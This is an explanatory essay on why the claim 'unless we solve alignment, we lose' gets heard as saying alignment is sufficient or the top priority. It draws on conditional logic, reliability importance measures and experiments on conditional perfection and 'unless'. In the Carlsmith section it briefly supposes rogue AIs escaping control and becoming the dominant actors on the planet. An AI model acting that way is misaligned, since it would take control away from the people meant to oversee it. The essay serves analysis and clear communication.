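# Why a claim that AI alignment is necessary is heard as a claim that it is enough, or that it matters most

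## What does "unless we solve alignment, we lose" literally say?

AI alignment, in the narrow sense, is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Many people who worry about advanced AI believe that a good future depends on it. If very capable systems come to pursue aims that nobody gave them, humans may permanently lose control of events, and success on other fronts would not make up for that. "Unless we solve alignment, we lose" is an invented example of how people express this belief. A person who says it is stating a necessary condition, meaning that a good outcome won't happen unless alignment is solved. Listeners often take the speaker to mean more than this. Some hear a promise that solving alignment would be enough, and others conclude that alignment is the main obstacle or should be funded first. These stronger claims may be true, but they need separate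 arguments.

### The literal content

With "unless" read as "if not", as is usual in elementary logic, the claim is that if nobody solves alignment, the outcome is bad. Alignment is either solved or unsolved, and the outcome is either good or bad, which makes four combinations. The speaker rules out only the combination of a good outcome and unsolved alignment. The claim still allows a bad outcome with alignment solved.

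In *Conditional Strengthening* (2001), the linguist von Fintel uses an analysis in which "if p, q" means that all relevant p-situations are q-situations. If p is "nobody solves alignment" and q is "we lose", the speaker is claiming that we lose in all relevant situations where nobody solves alignment. This leaves open what happens if someone does solve it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example that human life requires water and oxygen. No one infers from this that a planet with both must have people on it. Water and oxygen are necessary but not sufficient, because a sufficient condition guarantees the outcome. A condition can also be both, as being born within the sound of the Bow Bells is for being a Cockney, on the traditional definition. *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) points out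 that "necessary for" and "sufficient for" are converse relations. So if alignment is necessary for a good outcome, a good outcome is sufficient for concluding that somebody solved alignment. It doesn't follow that solving alignment would bring about a good outcome.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith counts people as having solved the problem if they build superintelligent AI agents and can safely use the agents' main abilities, without a "loss of control" in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. But he lists other ways not to fail. People could avoid the problem by never building such agents, or handle it by using them only for a narrow range of tasks or under heavy restrictions. If either is possible in practice, "unless we solve alignment, we lose" is false as it stands. A speaker can still defend it by saying those futures are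 not "relevant" in von Fintel's sense, because somebody is going to build the agents and use them fully. The listener may not share that assumption about what people will do.

Carlsmith also says that solving the problem in his sense is "very much not enough" to keep people safe from loss of control afterwards, even in the near term. By the time one developer succeeds, a rogue system built by someone else may already be loose, or the successful developer may have too little power relative to more reckless ones. Nothing in his definition requires anyone to use the technology well. Alignment in the narrow sense can therefore succeed and the outcome still be terrible, as when a totalitarian regime puts superintelligent AI to bad use, or a doomsday cult's AI sets out to destroy the world because the cult designed it to. The cult's AI has not gone rogue, because it is doing what its makers intended.

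### Necessary, sufficient, bottleneck, priority

Necessity is also easy to confuse with being the bottleneck or the priority. The bottleneck is the condition for which a given increase in probability would most improve the chance of overall success. The priority is the condition on which the next unit of money or effort would do the most good, so it also depends on how much money or effort it takes to make each condition more likely.

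An invented example separates all four. Suppose a good outcome requires three things: alignment, with probability 0.3; no seizure of power by a small group, with probability 0.8; and institutions that adapt to the new technology, with probability 0.9. If the three are independent and together are enough, the chance of success is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216. Assuming they are enough is generous, because conditions can each be necessary and still fall short together, and every further requirement would lower the chance of success.

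| Condition | Probability now | Chance of success if that probability rises by 0.1 | Chance of success if the condition is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.720 |
| No seizure of power | 0.8 | 0.243 | 0.270 |
| Institutions that adapt | 0.9 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

All three conditions are necessary, so "unless we solve alignment, we lose" would be equally true with either of the other two in place of alignment. None is sufficient. Even if alignment were certain, the chance of success would be only 0.72. Alignment is the bottleneck here because raising its probability by 0.1 adds 0.072 to the chance of success, while the same increase adds 0.027 for preventing a seizure of power and 0.024 for institutions.

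Whether alignment is also the priority depends on prices. Suppose an extra 0.1 of probability costs ten times as much for alignment as for preventing a seizure of power. The money that buys the full 0.1 on the seizure side, worth 0.027, then buys only 0.01 of alignment, worth 0.0072. Preventing a seizure of power is then the priority (assuming that institutional reform is no cheaper), while alignment remains the bottleneck. The ranking flips once alignment costs more than about 2.7 times as much per unit of probability (0.072 divided by 0.027).

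### The general rule, and where it fails

For independent conditions that are all necessary, the chance of success P is the product of the separate probabilities. Raise one of them, pᵢ, by a small amount d and leave the rest alone. The new total is (pᵢ + d) multiplied by all the other probabilities, so the gain is d times the product of the others, and that product is P divided by pᵢ:

marginal gain = P / pᵢ

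Reliability engineers call this quantity Birnbaum's measure of importance, and lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) give the same formula for a "series structure", a system that works only if every component works. Since P is common to all the conditions, the least probable one always has the largest marginal gain. In *Component Importance*, Rausand advises improving the weakest component of such a system. He also notes that a component's score depends on the structure of the system and the reliability of the other components, but not on its own reliability. Alignment scores 0.72 in the example because the other two conditions are fairly likely to be met. If they were very unlikely to be met, progress on alignment would raise P very little.

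Rausand also covers risk achievement worth, the measure that matches the specimen sentence. It is the chance that the system fails if one component has certainly failed, divided by the system's current chance of failure. In a series structure, this ratio is the same for every component. In the example, losing any one of the three conditions raises the chance of failure from 0.784 to 1, a ratio of about 1.28. "We fail without it" therefore does not rank the conditions. Anyone who hears a ranking in it has added information about probabilities or guessed what the speaker thinks about them.

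The rule also assumes that no condition can be bypassed. Suppose, in the spirit of Carlsmith's list, that there is some independent probability that nobody builds the dangerous agents, and that the other two conditions must hold either way. Alignment then matters only if someone does build them, so it is no longer strictly necessary. Once the probability that nobody builds them passes one third, preventing a seizure of power replaces alignment as the bottleneck, even though alignment is still the least probable of the three original conditions.

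Independence is the assumption less likely to hold. Miziuła and Navarro, in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components*, call it unrealistic in many practical situations. They give the example of a car's wheels, which share an environment and so tend to fail together. The same is plausible for AI, where a frantic race between developers could damage all three conditions at once. Miziuła and Navarro show that definitions of importance which agree under independence differ when components are dependent. One definition is the chance of success given that a component works, minus the chance given that it has failed. Another is the rate at which the chance of success rises as that component becomes more reliable, with the pattern of dependence held fixed.

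The gap is easy to see in an extreme case where, if alignment succeeds, nobody seizes power, and if nobody seizes power, institutions adapt. The chance of success is then 0.3, the smallest of the three probabilities. Raising alignment to 0.4 raises success to 0.4, while a small improvement in either of the others adds nothing. Yet preventing a seizure of power still looks important by the first definition, because success has probability 0.375 when nobody seizes power and zero when somebody does. Alignment would also be sufficient in this case, because it never occurs without the other two conditions.

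Real dependence presumably lies somewhere in between, and it may run in either direction. The chance of success always equals the probability of alignment multiplied by the probability that everything else goes well given alignment. Under independence the second factor was 0.72. Carlsmith hopes that safe, superintelligent help would improve governance and coordination, which would raise this factor, say to 0.85. But AI that reliably obeys its owners could also give a small group what it needs to take over, which might lower the factor to 0.5. If further progress on alignment left the factor unchanged, each 0.1 increase in the probability of alignment would raise the chance of success by 0.085 in the hopeful case and 0.05 in the bleak one. A reader who hears "alignment is enough" sets the second factor at 1, although the specimen sentence gives no value for it.

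### What speakers convey without saying it

So the stronger claims aren't part of the literal content, but listeners aren't foolish to hear them, since people routinely and rightly take more from a remark than its words contain. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) imagines someone asking how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and being told that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, the speaker has said only that the friend hasn't been to prison, but he has suggested something more, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person to give in to temptation. Grice calls this kind of suggestion implicature.

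Grice explains such suggestions by supposing that people in conversation cooperate. They expect each other to be truthful, relevant, and "as informative as is required" for the conversation's purpose. When a remark seems to fall short, the listener looks for a belief the speaker could hold that would make sense of it. Suppose a motorist says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the passer-by implies that it is open, or at least may be.

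Listeners expect a speaker to give enough information, so they compare what the speaker said with what the speaker could have said. On von Fintel's account, if a stronger claim would also have been relevant, a speaker who believed it should have made it, so the listener concludes that the speaker does not believe it. To conclude that the speaker thinks the stronger claim is false, the listener must also assume that the speaker has a definite opinion about it, and people easily forget this step. In another of Grice's examples, someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The vague answer conveys that the speaker does not know which town. Similarly, a person who says only that alignment is necessary may have no view about what else is necessary.

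"We lose whatever we do" would be a stronger claim, and a relevant one. A speaker who says only "unless we solve alignment, we lose" presumably does not believe it, and so leaves room for some future in which people solve alignment and do not lose. Listeners can fairly hear some hope in the sentence, but that hope is compatible with a chance of success, given alignment, of 0.72 or of 0.05.

Grice also supplies a test: a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause, without contradiction, because what is said can be true while what is implicated is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do, but the speaker can add, "Indeed, all do". Similarly, a speaker can consistently say, "Unless we solve alignment, we lose, and we may well lose even if we solve it", or, "Unless we solve alignment, we lose, but the next million should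 go to preventing coups, because alignment research already has more money than it can use." But "Unless we solve alignment, we lose, though we might be fine without solving it" is a contradiction. The test confirms that neither sufficiency nor priority is part of the literal meaning. It does not prove that the speaker conveyed either one, because a speaker could just as consistently deny something the listener had merely assumed.

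What a remark suggests depends on the question listeners think it answers. Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, models conversation as a joint inquiry organised around a question under discussion. The question has a set of possible answers, and a remark is relevant if it helps to choose among them. Often nobody has asked the question aloud, so listeners infer it from context, emphasis and what they know of each other's aims. Practical goals influence which question they infer, so someone with a budget to spend will tend to hear remarks as bearing on the budget. Roberts adds that cooperative speakers prefer a complete answer to a partial one.

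Listeners infer different things from "unless we solve alignment, we lose" depending on the question it answers. If the question is "Could we skip alignment and still be fine?", the sentence answers it completely, with a no, and the listener has nothing to infer. If the question is "What would it take for AI to go well?", the sentence looks like a list of requirements, and a listener who expects the whole list will conclude that alignment is the only requirement. If the question is "Where should the next grant go?", the sentence hardly answers it, because it contains no comparison and no costs. The listener makes it an answer by assuming the speaker thinks the grant should go to alignment, just as a motorist who needs petrol and is told there is a garage nearby assumes it is open.

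### Two readings with different causes

In the sufficiency reading, listeners hear "we fail without X" as "we succeed with X", and so misjudge what happens once people have solved alignment. They do this mainly because they treat the speaker's answer as complete. Linguists call the resulting shift from "if" to "if and only if" conditional perfection. In the priority reading, listeners take "X is necessary" to mean that X is the bottleneck or should come first. They can accept that other conditions exist, but they make a mistake in ranking X above them. This mistake starts with the question of why the speaker mentioned X rather than another condition. Listeners may assume that X was mentioned because it is relevant to a decision. They may also be following a general habit of singling out one of several necessary factors as "the cause", which people do even when there is no speaker to interpret.

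Because the two readings have different causes, correcting one may not correct the other. A listener can agree that solving alignment would not be enough and still think that alignment deserves the next grant. Someone who thinks the money should go elsewhere first, perhaps because progress on alignment is too expensive, may still believe that solving it would be enough.

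## Why does "we fail without it" sound like "we succeed with it"?

In 1971, the linguists Geis and Zwicky observed that their students took "if" to mean "if and only if." They called this shift conditional perfection. Their best-known example is "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." The speaker hasn't said what happens if you don't mow the lawn, but listeners tend to conclude that you won't get the money. In another of their examples, someone who hears "If John leans out of that window any further, he'll fall" concludes that John will be all right if he stays where he is.

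People can also perfect "Unless we solve alignment, we lose" by adding "If we solve alignment, we don't lose", which means that alignment is enough. Anything that leads people to perfect conditionals should therefore also lead them to hear the original sentence as a claim that alignment is enough.

### Horn's explanation, and what it leaves out

Critics soon found conditionals that nobody perfects, although Geis and Zwicky had thought perfection was "highly regular". "If John quits, he will be replaced" doesn't suggest that John will keep his job if he stays, because his employer might be unhappy with his work. Von Fintel recounts that the linguist Lilje doubted even the lawn example. A child who wants five dollars but hates mowing could sensibly ask whether cleaning the garage would do instead, and the offer might be only the first of several ways to earn the money.

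Von Fintel agrees with Lilje and adds the case of a wealthy aunt who promises a C-average student five dollars if he gets a B on the next history test. If the student took this to mean "only if you get a B," he would have to be careful not to get an A. Instead, he learns that another C will earn him nothing. Similarly, the child offered five dollars for mowing learns that the money isn't free, but not that mowing is the only chore that pays.

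In 2000, Horn, another linguist, proposed an explanation for this weaker inference. A speaker who says only "if p, q" presumably doesn't believe the stronger claim "q, no matter what". Listeners reason the same way when they hear some hope in the example sentence because the speaker didn't say "We lose whatever we do".

Horn thought he could get from there to full perfection. He held that speakers say no more than they need to, so a condition must be worth mentioning, and he could see no better reason to mention one than that it is necessary for the result. Von Fintel replies that a condition can be worth mentioning simply because it is one of several that would bring the result about. Someone who says that we will lose if alignment fails may have picked that way of losing because it is the most likely, or because the audience can do something about it, and neither reason implies that it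 is the only way.

### From silence to "only"

Von Fintel's own explanation of full perfection starts from how people understand answers. If someone asks who left the party early and hears "Robin and Hilary", they conclude that nobody else did. In this exhaustive reading, the listener treats whatever the speaker left out as false. People can read a conditional the same way when it answers a question about what would make something happen. Von Fintel borrows the linguist Cornulier's example of a bus notice saying that people may sit in a certain seat if they are disabled or over 70. Passengers conclude that nobody else may sit there, because whoever wrote the notice knew the rules and had no chance to add to it later.

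Applied to the specimen, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The listener takes the speaker to be answering the question "What would make us lose?" and expects a complete answer.
2. The speaker names one thing, that nobody solves alignment.
3. The speaker has not said "If a small group seizes power with AI that obeys it, we lose", or mentioned any other way of losing after alignment has been solved.
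4. The listener assumes that a speaker who believed in these other dangers would have mentioned them, and concludes that the speaker doesn't believe in them.
5. The listener also assumes that the speaker has a definite opinion about each of them, and concludes that the speaker thinks they are not routes to losing. Silence has become denial.
6. Failed alignment is now the only route to losing. Solving alignment closes it, so solving alignment is enough.

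Step 6 doesn't follow from step 5 without further assumptions. If it's false that we lose whenever a small group seizes power, then some seizures of power wouldn't make us lose, but the listener concludes that none of them would. Cariani and Rips's *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection* sets out two assumptions that would justify this conclusion. One is that each condition settles the matter one way or the other, so that if a seizure of power doesn't guarantee losing, it guarantees not losing. The other is that the alternatives the listener has in mind cover every relevant possibility. Both are hard to believe about AI, because how a seizure of power turned out would depend on who did it, and nobody has a full list of the ways things could go wrong.

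Listeners can also perfect a conditional, hearing "if" as "only if", just within the topic under discussion. In an example from von Fintel, someone asks a friend, "Will you be upset if I call you at home tonight?" and she answers that she will be if he calls after midnight. He can conclude that an earlier call is fine, but not that he may insult her during it, because only the time was at issue. In a conversation about technical failures, a listener might similarly take alignment to be the only technical problem that could make us lose, and still worry about coups.

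The usual logic of implicature could also lead listeners to the opposite conclusion. The speaker could have made the stronger claim "We lose if and only if nobody solves alignment", so listeners should infer that the speaker doesn't believe it, and that solving alignment might not be enough. One early explanation for why they don't was that the stronger sentence is longer, and the speaker may just have wanted to be brief. But a full list of ways to lose would be longer too, so this explanation would also remove the reason for the exhaustive reading. Von Fintel instead adopts a rule from the linguist Matsumoto. Roughly, listeners compare a positive statement with statements that make further positive claims, and not with ones that add a denial. It is natural to say "not only some but all", and strange to say "not only some but some and not all". So listeners ask why the speaker didn't say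 "alignment and coups", but not why the speaker didn't say "alignment and nothing else".

On this account, whether people hear "we fail without alignment" as "we succeed with it" depends on the question they think the sentence answers. They shouldn't hear it that way if someone has asked what happens when nobody solves alignment, since the speaker is then describing the results of that one failure. They also shouldn't if the question calls for only one example. In von Fintel's example, a visitor asks where to buy Italian newspapers and needs only one convenient shop. Similarly, a person who asks "What's one way this could go badly?" has no reason to think that failed alignment is the only way.

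### What happens when researchers change the question

Farr (2011), in *Focus Influences the Presence of Conditional Perfection*, tested von Fintel's idea on students in Frankfurt. They read, in German, about a seafood stall where an eel and a pike each bring in 2.50 euros. An employee who has forgotten the prices asks a colleague either "What happens if I sell an eel?" or "When do I get 2.50 euros?" Either way, the colleague answers, "If you sell an eel, you get 2.50 euros." Farr asked 48 students whether this answered the question sufficiently. They judged the answer insufficient in 16.3% of cases when the employee asked about the eel, and in 89.2% when she asked about the money.

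But a student could say no without perfecting anything. The colleague's answer about the money leaves out the pike, so it is incomplete even if she meant it literally. In a second experiment, Farr asked 33 students whether the answer was true. It is literally true, but they said no in 56.6% of cases after the question about the money and 11.1% after the question about the eel. This is better evidence of perfection, though some students may have rejected the answer because they could think of a better one. Farr thinks that is a problem for experiments on the word "or" but matters less for "if", because the alternatives are open-ended. Her story, however, gives students a specific alternative, the pike.

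In *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, accepted by the *Journal of Semantics*, Evcen, Bale and Barner asked people to draw a conclusion from a speaker's answer instead of judging it. Participants watched videos in which a woman called Mary pressed a red, a blue and an orange button and heard an animal sound from each through headphones. Another character then asked her a question, and she replied, "If you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking." The participants, who never heard the sounds, had to say whether the orange button would also play a dog barking. Someone who took Mary literally should answer "can't tell", while someone who perfected her statement should answer "no".

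The first experiment had 98 participants after exclusions, in three groups that each heard a different question. "No" answers averaged 65% when the question was which of the buttons would play a dog sound, 22% when it was what would happen if the questioner pressed the blue button, and 29% when it was what would happen if the questioner pressed "the buttons". The wording "which of these buttons" might suggest that there is only one, so the researchers ran two follow-ups with 32 people each. "No" answers averaged 77% with "which buttons" and 86% with "what buttons".

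In a second experiment with 55 participants, the buttons were triangles and squares in different colours. The question was whether the triangles or the squares would play a dog. Sometimes Mary gave more detail than the question required and named only the blue square. In 84% of those cases, participants said that the red square would not play a dog, although nobody had asked about colours. Evcen and colleagues note that some participants may have replaced the question with a more specific one. If people do the same with AI, a speaker who is asked whether the danger is technical or political failure and answers "failed alignment" may seem to be ruling out other technical failures too.

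The third experiment tested the assumption in step 5, that the speaker has a definite opinion about the alternatives. Its 72 participants always heard the question about which button would play a dog, but in some trials Mary had pressed all three buttons and in others only two. Participants answered that the orange button wouldn't play a dog 72% of the time on average when she had tried it, compared with 21% when she hadn't. So people mostly stopped treating her silence as denial when they could see that she didn't know what the button did.

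### Why other experiments found nothing

Cariani and Rips ran seven experiments on college students and got a very different result. In a typical item, John has taken a test and the participant imagines asking Mary about it. She replies, "If John understood Chapter 5, then John did well on the test." Participants then learn that John did well and say whether Mary's statement implies that he understood Chapter 5. It implies this only if they have perfected the statement, reading "if" as "if and only if", since otherwise John might have done well for some other reason.

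It made no reliable difference whether the participant had asked Mary for "all the ways" John could do well or for all the things that could happen if he had understood Chapter 5. The expected pattern didn't appear in a version that checked that participants remembered the question, or in one that told them Mary knew all the ways and was willing to give them. It did appear when Mary added that this was "the ONLY way" John could have done well, or introduced her answer with "Here are ALL of them". So participants could draw the conclusion when they were told the answer was complete, but they didn't assume that it was. In an earlier draft, Cariani and Rips report asking people directly whether Mary had mentioned all the ways. They said yes on only 14.5% of trials, even though they knew she had the information and was willing to share it.

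Evcen and colleagues review a study by Grusdt and colleagues that used colliding blocks. Its result falls in between, since the question had a small and inconsistent effect. Evcen and colleagues suspect that the tasks explain the difference. Their own participants guessed about the world, as people do in conversation. Cariani and Rips's participants had to keep a question and a conditional in mind and judge what followed from them, which is harder and less natural.

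The number of alternatives may also matter. Mary has three buttons, and participants can see all of them. There are countless ways to do well on a test, including cheating and lucky guesses, so nobody expects a complete list. Cariani and Rips found some evidence against this explanation. A few of their stories limited the alternatives, for example to two brands of fertiliser, and participants accepted the inferences less often in these stories (68%) than in the others (81%). However, the experiment used a plain yes-or-no question, and the gap was similar for inferences that don't depend on perfection. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if the question called for a complete list and the list was short.

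The future of AI resembles John's test more than Mary's buttons, because the ways to fail are open-ended and no speaker has tried them all. Listeners who keep this in mind should be slow to hear "we fail without alignment" as "alignment is enough". Listeners are more likely to make this mistake when somebody has already narrowed the discussion to a few options, or when they think the speaker is an expert who must have considered everything.

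### Which meaning comes first

The six steps above suggest that listeners first understand the literal meaning and then work out the stronger one. There is some evidence for the reverse order. In *Already Perfect*, a conference poster, Evcen and Barner describe five experiments in which people judged whether sentences matched pictures. Participants gave perfected readings faster than literal ones. In one experiment, 90 people did the task while remembering a pattern of dots. People with less attention to spare perfected more, whereas they should have perfected less if perfection were an extra step. Evcen and Barner conclude that listeners begin with "only if" and fall back on the literal meaning when the context doesn't support the stronger one.

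This would make the sufficiency reading especially likely among people who are skimming or distracted, because rejecting it would take extra effort. That needn't conflict with the button experiments. Evcen and colleagues suggest that listeners may assume a speaker is well informed until they see evidence of ignorance. Participants had just seen such evidence when Mary skipped a button, but someone who reads a single sentence about alignment usually hasn't.

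But few studies have measured the effort involved, and Evcen and Barner say that the results conflict. Some researchers also doubt that perfection is regular, and explain the results of reasoning experiments differently. They suggest that people who have heard "if p, q" and then learn that q is true are surprised, because they expected to hear about p. Some adjust easily and accept p. Others refuse, which takes more effort. On that explanation, the literal-minded answer still takes more effort, but people arrive at the perfected meaning while trying to make sense of an odd sequence of statements, rather than starting with it.

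### Warning, forecast or advice?

The purpose of a conditional may matter as much as the question it answers. Boukendour (2025), in *Discourse conditions for conditional perfection*, proposes that people perfect a conditional (hear "if" as "if and only if") when they both expect the speaker to list everything that would bring about the result and think the speaker can do so.

Boukendour argues that promises and threats meet both conditions because the speaker controls the outcome. Someone who says "If you help me clean up, I'll drive you to the station" decides what earns a lift, and the listener needs to know the terms. She gave fourteen English speakers a dialogue in which Al asks why he should make Bo coffee, and Bo replies that if he does, she'll give him a cookie. Al doesn't make the coffee. Eleven of the fourteen said that Bo didn't give him a cookie, and three said they didn't know.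 Al had asked for a reason to make coffee, not for all the ways to get a cookie, so Boukendour attributes the result to the promise itself. The evidence is thin because the sample is small and because someone who understood only that Al had to do something to get a cookie would probably also answer "no", since he does nothing else to earn one.

Boukendour says that people don't hear "if" as "only if" when it comes in advice. Nobody who hears "If you run often, you'll improve your cardiovascular health" thinks that swimming is useless. With ordinary assertions, it depends on the context. A commuter who remarks that the trains will be cancelled if it snows isn't listing every possible cause. But if the head of the railway says the same to a senator who has asked about cancellations this winter, the senator may reasonably take snow to be the only expected cause.

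Boukendour thinks that experiments such as Cariani and Rips's gave mixed results because they varied only the question and neglected the speaker's authority. That can't be the whole explanation. In one version of Cariani and Rips's experiment, participants had asked Mary for all the ways John could do well, and they knew that she had all the information and was willing to share it. Both of Boukendour's conditions seem to hold there, but Cariani and Rips still found no reliable effect, although one of the two inferences they tested came close to showing one.

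By Boukendour's test, "Unless we solve alignment, we lose" is an assertion about the world. It sounds a little like a threat, but the speaker isn't offering to make us lose. The test is whether a listener can naturally reply by adding another condition. If someone offers you a lift, it is odd to reply "Actually, you'll also drive me if I wash the dog", because only the driver can set the terms. But it is natural to reply to the claim about alignment with "Actually, we also lose if someone seizes power".

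If listeners take "we fail without alignment" as a forecast, whether they infer that alignment is enough should depend on the setting. They should rarely infer it from a passing remark, but often when a recognised expert is answering a legislator who has asked what could go wrong. If they take the claim as advice to work on alignment, they should be less inclined to think that alignment is enough, just as they don't think that running is the only route to good health. They may still conclude that alignment should come first.

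A warning is harder to classify. Unlike someone making a threat, the speaker doesn't control the outcome, but does want to change what people do. It would be pointless to tell John not to lean out any further if he was going to fall anyway, so listeners assume that heeding a warning helps. They can easily go from "it helps" to "it keeps us safe". Farr cites earlier work suggesting that in promises, threats and warnings, speakers often can't take back the inference from "if p, q" to "if not p, not q". On that evidence, people who hear the specimen as a warning should be the most likely to think that solving alignment is enough, and the hardest to convince otherwise. Yet a speaker can easily cancel the inference from the specimen, which suggests that it is weaker here than in the warning to John.

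None of these experiments used claims about AI, and none used "unless", which people may interpret differently from "if". A direct test would vary the question that precedes the specimen and the speaker's expertise, then ask participants whether we could still lose after somebody solved alignment.

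## Does the choice of wording change what people hear?

"Every student will succeed unless he goofs off" leads most people to expect the students who goof off to fail, but "No student will succeed unless he works hard" doesn't lead them to expect all the hard workers to pass. "Unless" seems to express a two-way claim after "every" and a one-way claim after "no".

Claims about AI can take either form. "We lose unless we solve alignment" resembles the sentence about goofing off, and "No future goes well unless we solve alignment" resembles the one about hard work. If every future is either good or bad, and "unless" just means "if not", these two claims are true in the same circumstances, so any difference in what people hear must come from the wording.

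### Is the two-way reading part of the meaning?

In *Exceptive Conditionals*, von Fintel (1991) rejected the textbook view that "unless" means "if not" and proposed that it means something like "in all cases except". So "I will leave unless Bill calls soon" means that I leave in all the relevant circumstances except those in which Bill calls soon. Von Fintel added a uniqueness condition, which requires the exception to be the smallest one that makes the rest of the claim true.

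To apply this to alignment, let C be the relevant futures, R the ones in which somebody solves alignment, and M the ones in which we lose. "We lose unless we solve alignment" then makes two claims:

1. Every future in C that is not in R is in M.
2. If setting aside some other group of futures would also leave only losing ones, that group contains all of R.

Suppose that in one of the futures in R, people solve alignment and lose anyway. If we took that future out of the exception, all the futures outside the exception would still be losing ones. But this smaller exception doesn't contain all of R, so claim 2 is false. The sentence can therefore be true only if nobody ever loses after solving alignment. If von Fintel's account is right, a listener who hears "alignment is enough" has understood the sentence correctly.

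The uniqueness condition explains why, as the linguist Geis observed, it sounds wrong to say that a professor will pass you unless you fail the final and unless you get a bad mark on your paper. The same sentence sounds fine with "if you don't" in place of "unless you". If failing the final is the only exception, a bad mark on the paper can't be another.

But the condition causes problems with "no" and "never". Leslie (2008), in *"If", "Unless", and Quantification*, considers the sentence "John never succeeds unless he works hard". On von Fintel's account, the sentence is false if John ever works hard and fails. Leslie thinks it can be true even if John finds his coursework extremely difficult and sometimes fails despite his best efforts.

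Leslie rewrites the uniqueness condition so that its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. On her account, "Every student will succeed unless he goofs off" means both that every student who doesn't goof off succeeds and that every student who succeeds doesn't goof off. "No student will succeed unless he works hard" means that no student who avoids hard work succeeds, and that no student who succeeds avoids hard work. Here the second claim adds nothing, because "no A is B" is equivalent to "no B is A". She can therefore give "unless" a single meaning and still explain why people hear the two sentences differently.

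When a sentence has no word like "every" or "never", Leslie assumes a silent "every". So on her account too, "We lose unless we solve alignment" literally means that we don't lose if we solve it.

Nadathur and Lassiter argue in *Unless, exceptives, and the pragmatics of conditionals* that the two-way reading of "unless" is an implicature, even after "every". The first of their three tests is Grice's cancellation test. In an example they found in ordinary use, someone writes that Mantou is always late unless she's already out, then adds that in that case she's often just less late. If the two-way reading were part of the meaning of "unless", this would be as contradictory as saying that violets are always blue but sometimes aren't.

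The second test is whether a speaker can state the inference outright without sounding repetitive. "Always be yourself, unless you are Fernando Torres. Then always be someone else" passes, but ending the same advice with "Otherwise always be yourself" would be repetitive. Speakers can also raise doubts about an implicature. Someone who says "The answer is no unless you ask" can add that it might still be no if you do ask, but can't add that it might be yes if you don't.

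### The marble experiment

Nadathur and Lassiter then tested how much the wording matters. They recruited 160 people online and excluded five whose native language wasn't English. Participants looked at pictures of 20 red and blue marbles, some with dots, and judged sentences true or false. The test sentences were "Every marble has a dot unless it is blue" and "No marble has a dot unless it is blue", plus versions with "if it is not" instead of "unless it is". Some trials swapped the colours.

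All the red marbles had dots in the "every" trials and none did in the "no" trials, so they always fitted the sentence. Only the blue marbles varied. The table gives the percentage of answers in which people judged each sentence true.

| Blue marbles in the picture | "Every … unless" | "Every … if not" | "No … unless" | "No … if not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All differ from the red ones, so the two-way claim is true | 98% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
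| Mixed: some have dots and some don't | 41–66% | 67–79% | 73–79% | 73–81% |
| All match the red ones, so colour makes no difference | 15% | 67% | 6% | 60% |

The mixed pictures matter most because the one-way claim is true of them and the two-way claim is false. If the two-way claim were part of the meaning of "every … unless", almost all participants should have rejected the sentence for these pictures. They accepted it 41 to 66% of the time, compared with only 2.4% for plainly false sentences. They accepted the version with "if not" more often, so "unless" did push them towards the two-way reading.

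This is what one would expect from an implicature. Nadathur and Lassiter cite earlier research in which people rejected true sentences with false implicatures between 15% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of implicature. Even "if not" fell well short of full acceptance in the mixed pictures, presumably because some participants read it as "if and only if not". The results suggest a preference for the two-way reading that is stronger with some wordings than others, rather than a rule about what "unless" means. But the percentages combine everyone's answers, so they could hide a minority for whom the two-way reading is part of the meaning of "every … unless".

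In the mixed results, acceptance of "every … unless" was lowest, at 41%, when only a fifth of the blue marbles had dots, and highest, at 66%, when four fifths did. This is odd, because a picture with few dotted blue marbles comes closer to fitting the two-way claim. Perhaps exceptions to a pattern stand out more when there are few of them.

In the pictures where colour made no difference, "unless" did much worse than "if not". Nadathur and Lassiter conclude that a speaker who uses "unless" assumes the exception makes some difference. So someone who believes we lose whatever we do can't properly say "We lose unless we solve alignment". The "unless" wording therefore gives listeners stronger reason to hope than "if we don't solve alignment" would. But the hope can be very slight, since a single blue marble without a dot in the pictures is enough to make a difference.

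### Why "unless" pushes harder than "if not"

Nadathur and Lassiter's explanation is that "unless" directs attention to the exception. If someone says "Robin will come to the party unless you invite Xavier. In that case…", the listener expects to hear what happens if you invite Xavier. After "Robin will come if you don't invite Xavier. In that case…", the listener expects to hear what happens if you don't. Similarly, "We lose unless we solve alignment" makes people think about futures in which somebody has solved it. The speaker has said nothing definite about those futures, so listeners fill in the outcome themselves.

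Listeners have a particular reason to think that solving alignment is enough if they take the speaker to be answering a yes-or-no question. Suppose someone asks an expert, "Are we going to lose?" and hears, "Yes, unless we solve alignment." This answers the question only for futures in which nobody solves alignment. A listener who expects a complete answer will infer that we don't lose in the other futures, since otherwise the expert could have just said "yes." This assumes that the expert has a definite opinion.

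Nadathur and Lassiter can't explain why "unless" stops conveying more than "if not" after "no". The reason may not be that "no" is negative, because "few" is negative too, and the difference returned with "few" in a second experiment. When 60% of the blue marbles had dots, people accepted "Few marbles have a dot unless they are blue" 68% of the time and the "if not" version 79% of the time. Nadathur and Lassiter consider the evidence on negative words in general inconclusive.

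### From marbles to AI

Participants in the experiments read nothing about policy, so applying these results to claims about AI is an extrapolation. The closest match to "We lose unless we solve alignment" is the sentence "The selected marble has a dot unless it is blue", used in extra trials about a single marble drawn at random. Neither sentence contains "every" or "no". The answers in these trials were statistically indistinguishable from those for sentences with "every".

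If the pattern carries over, "We lose unless we solve alignment" should lead more people to think alignment is enough than "We lose if we don't solve alignment" would. "No future goes well unless we solve alignment" should mislead fewer people. Some would still misread it, since about a quarter of answers also rejected the "no" sentences in the mixed pictures.

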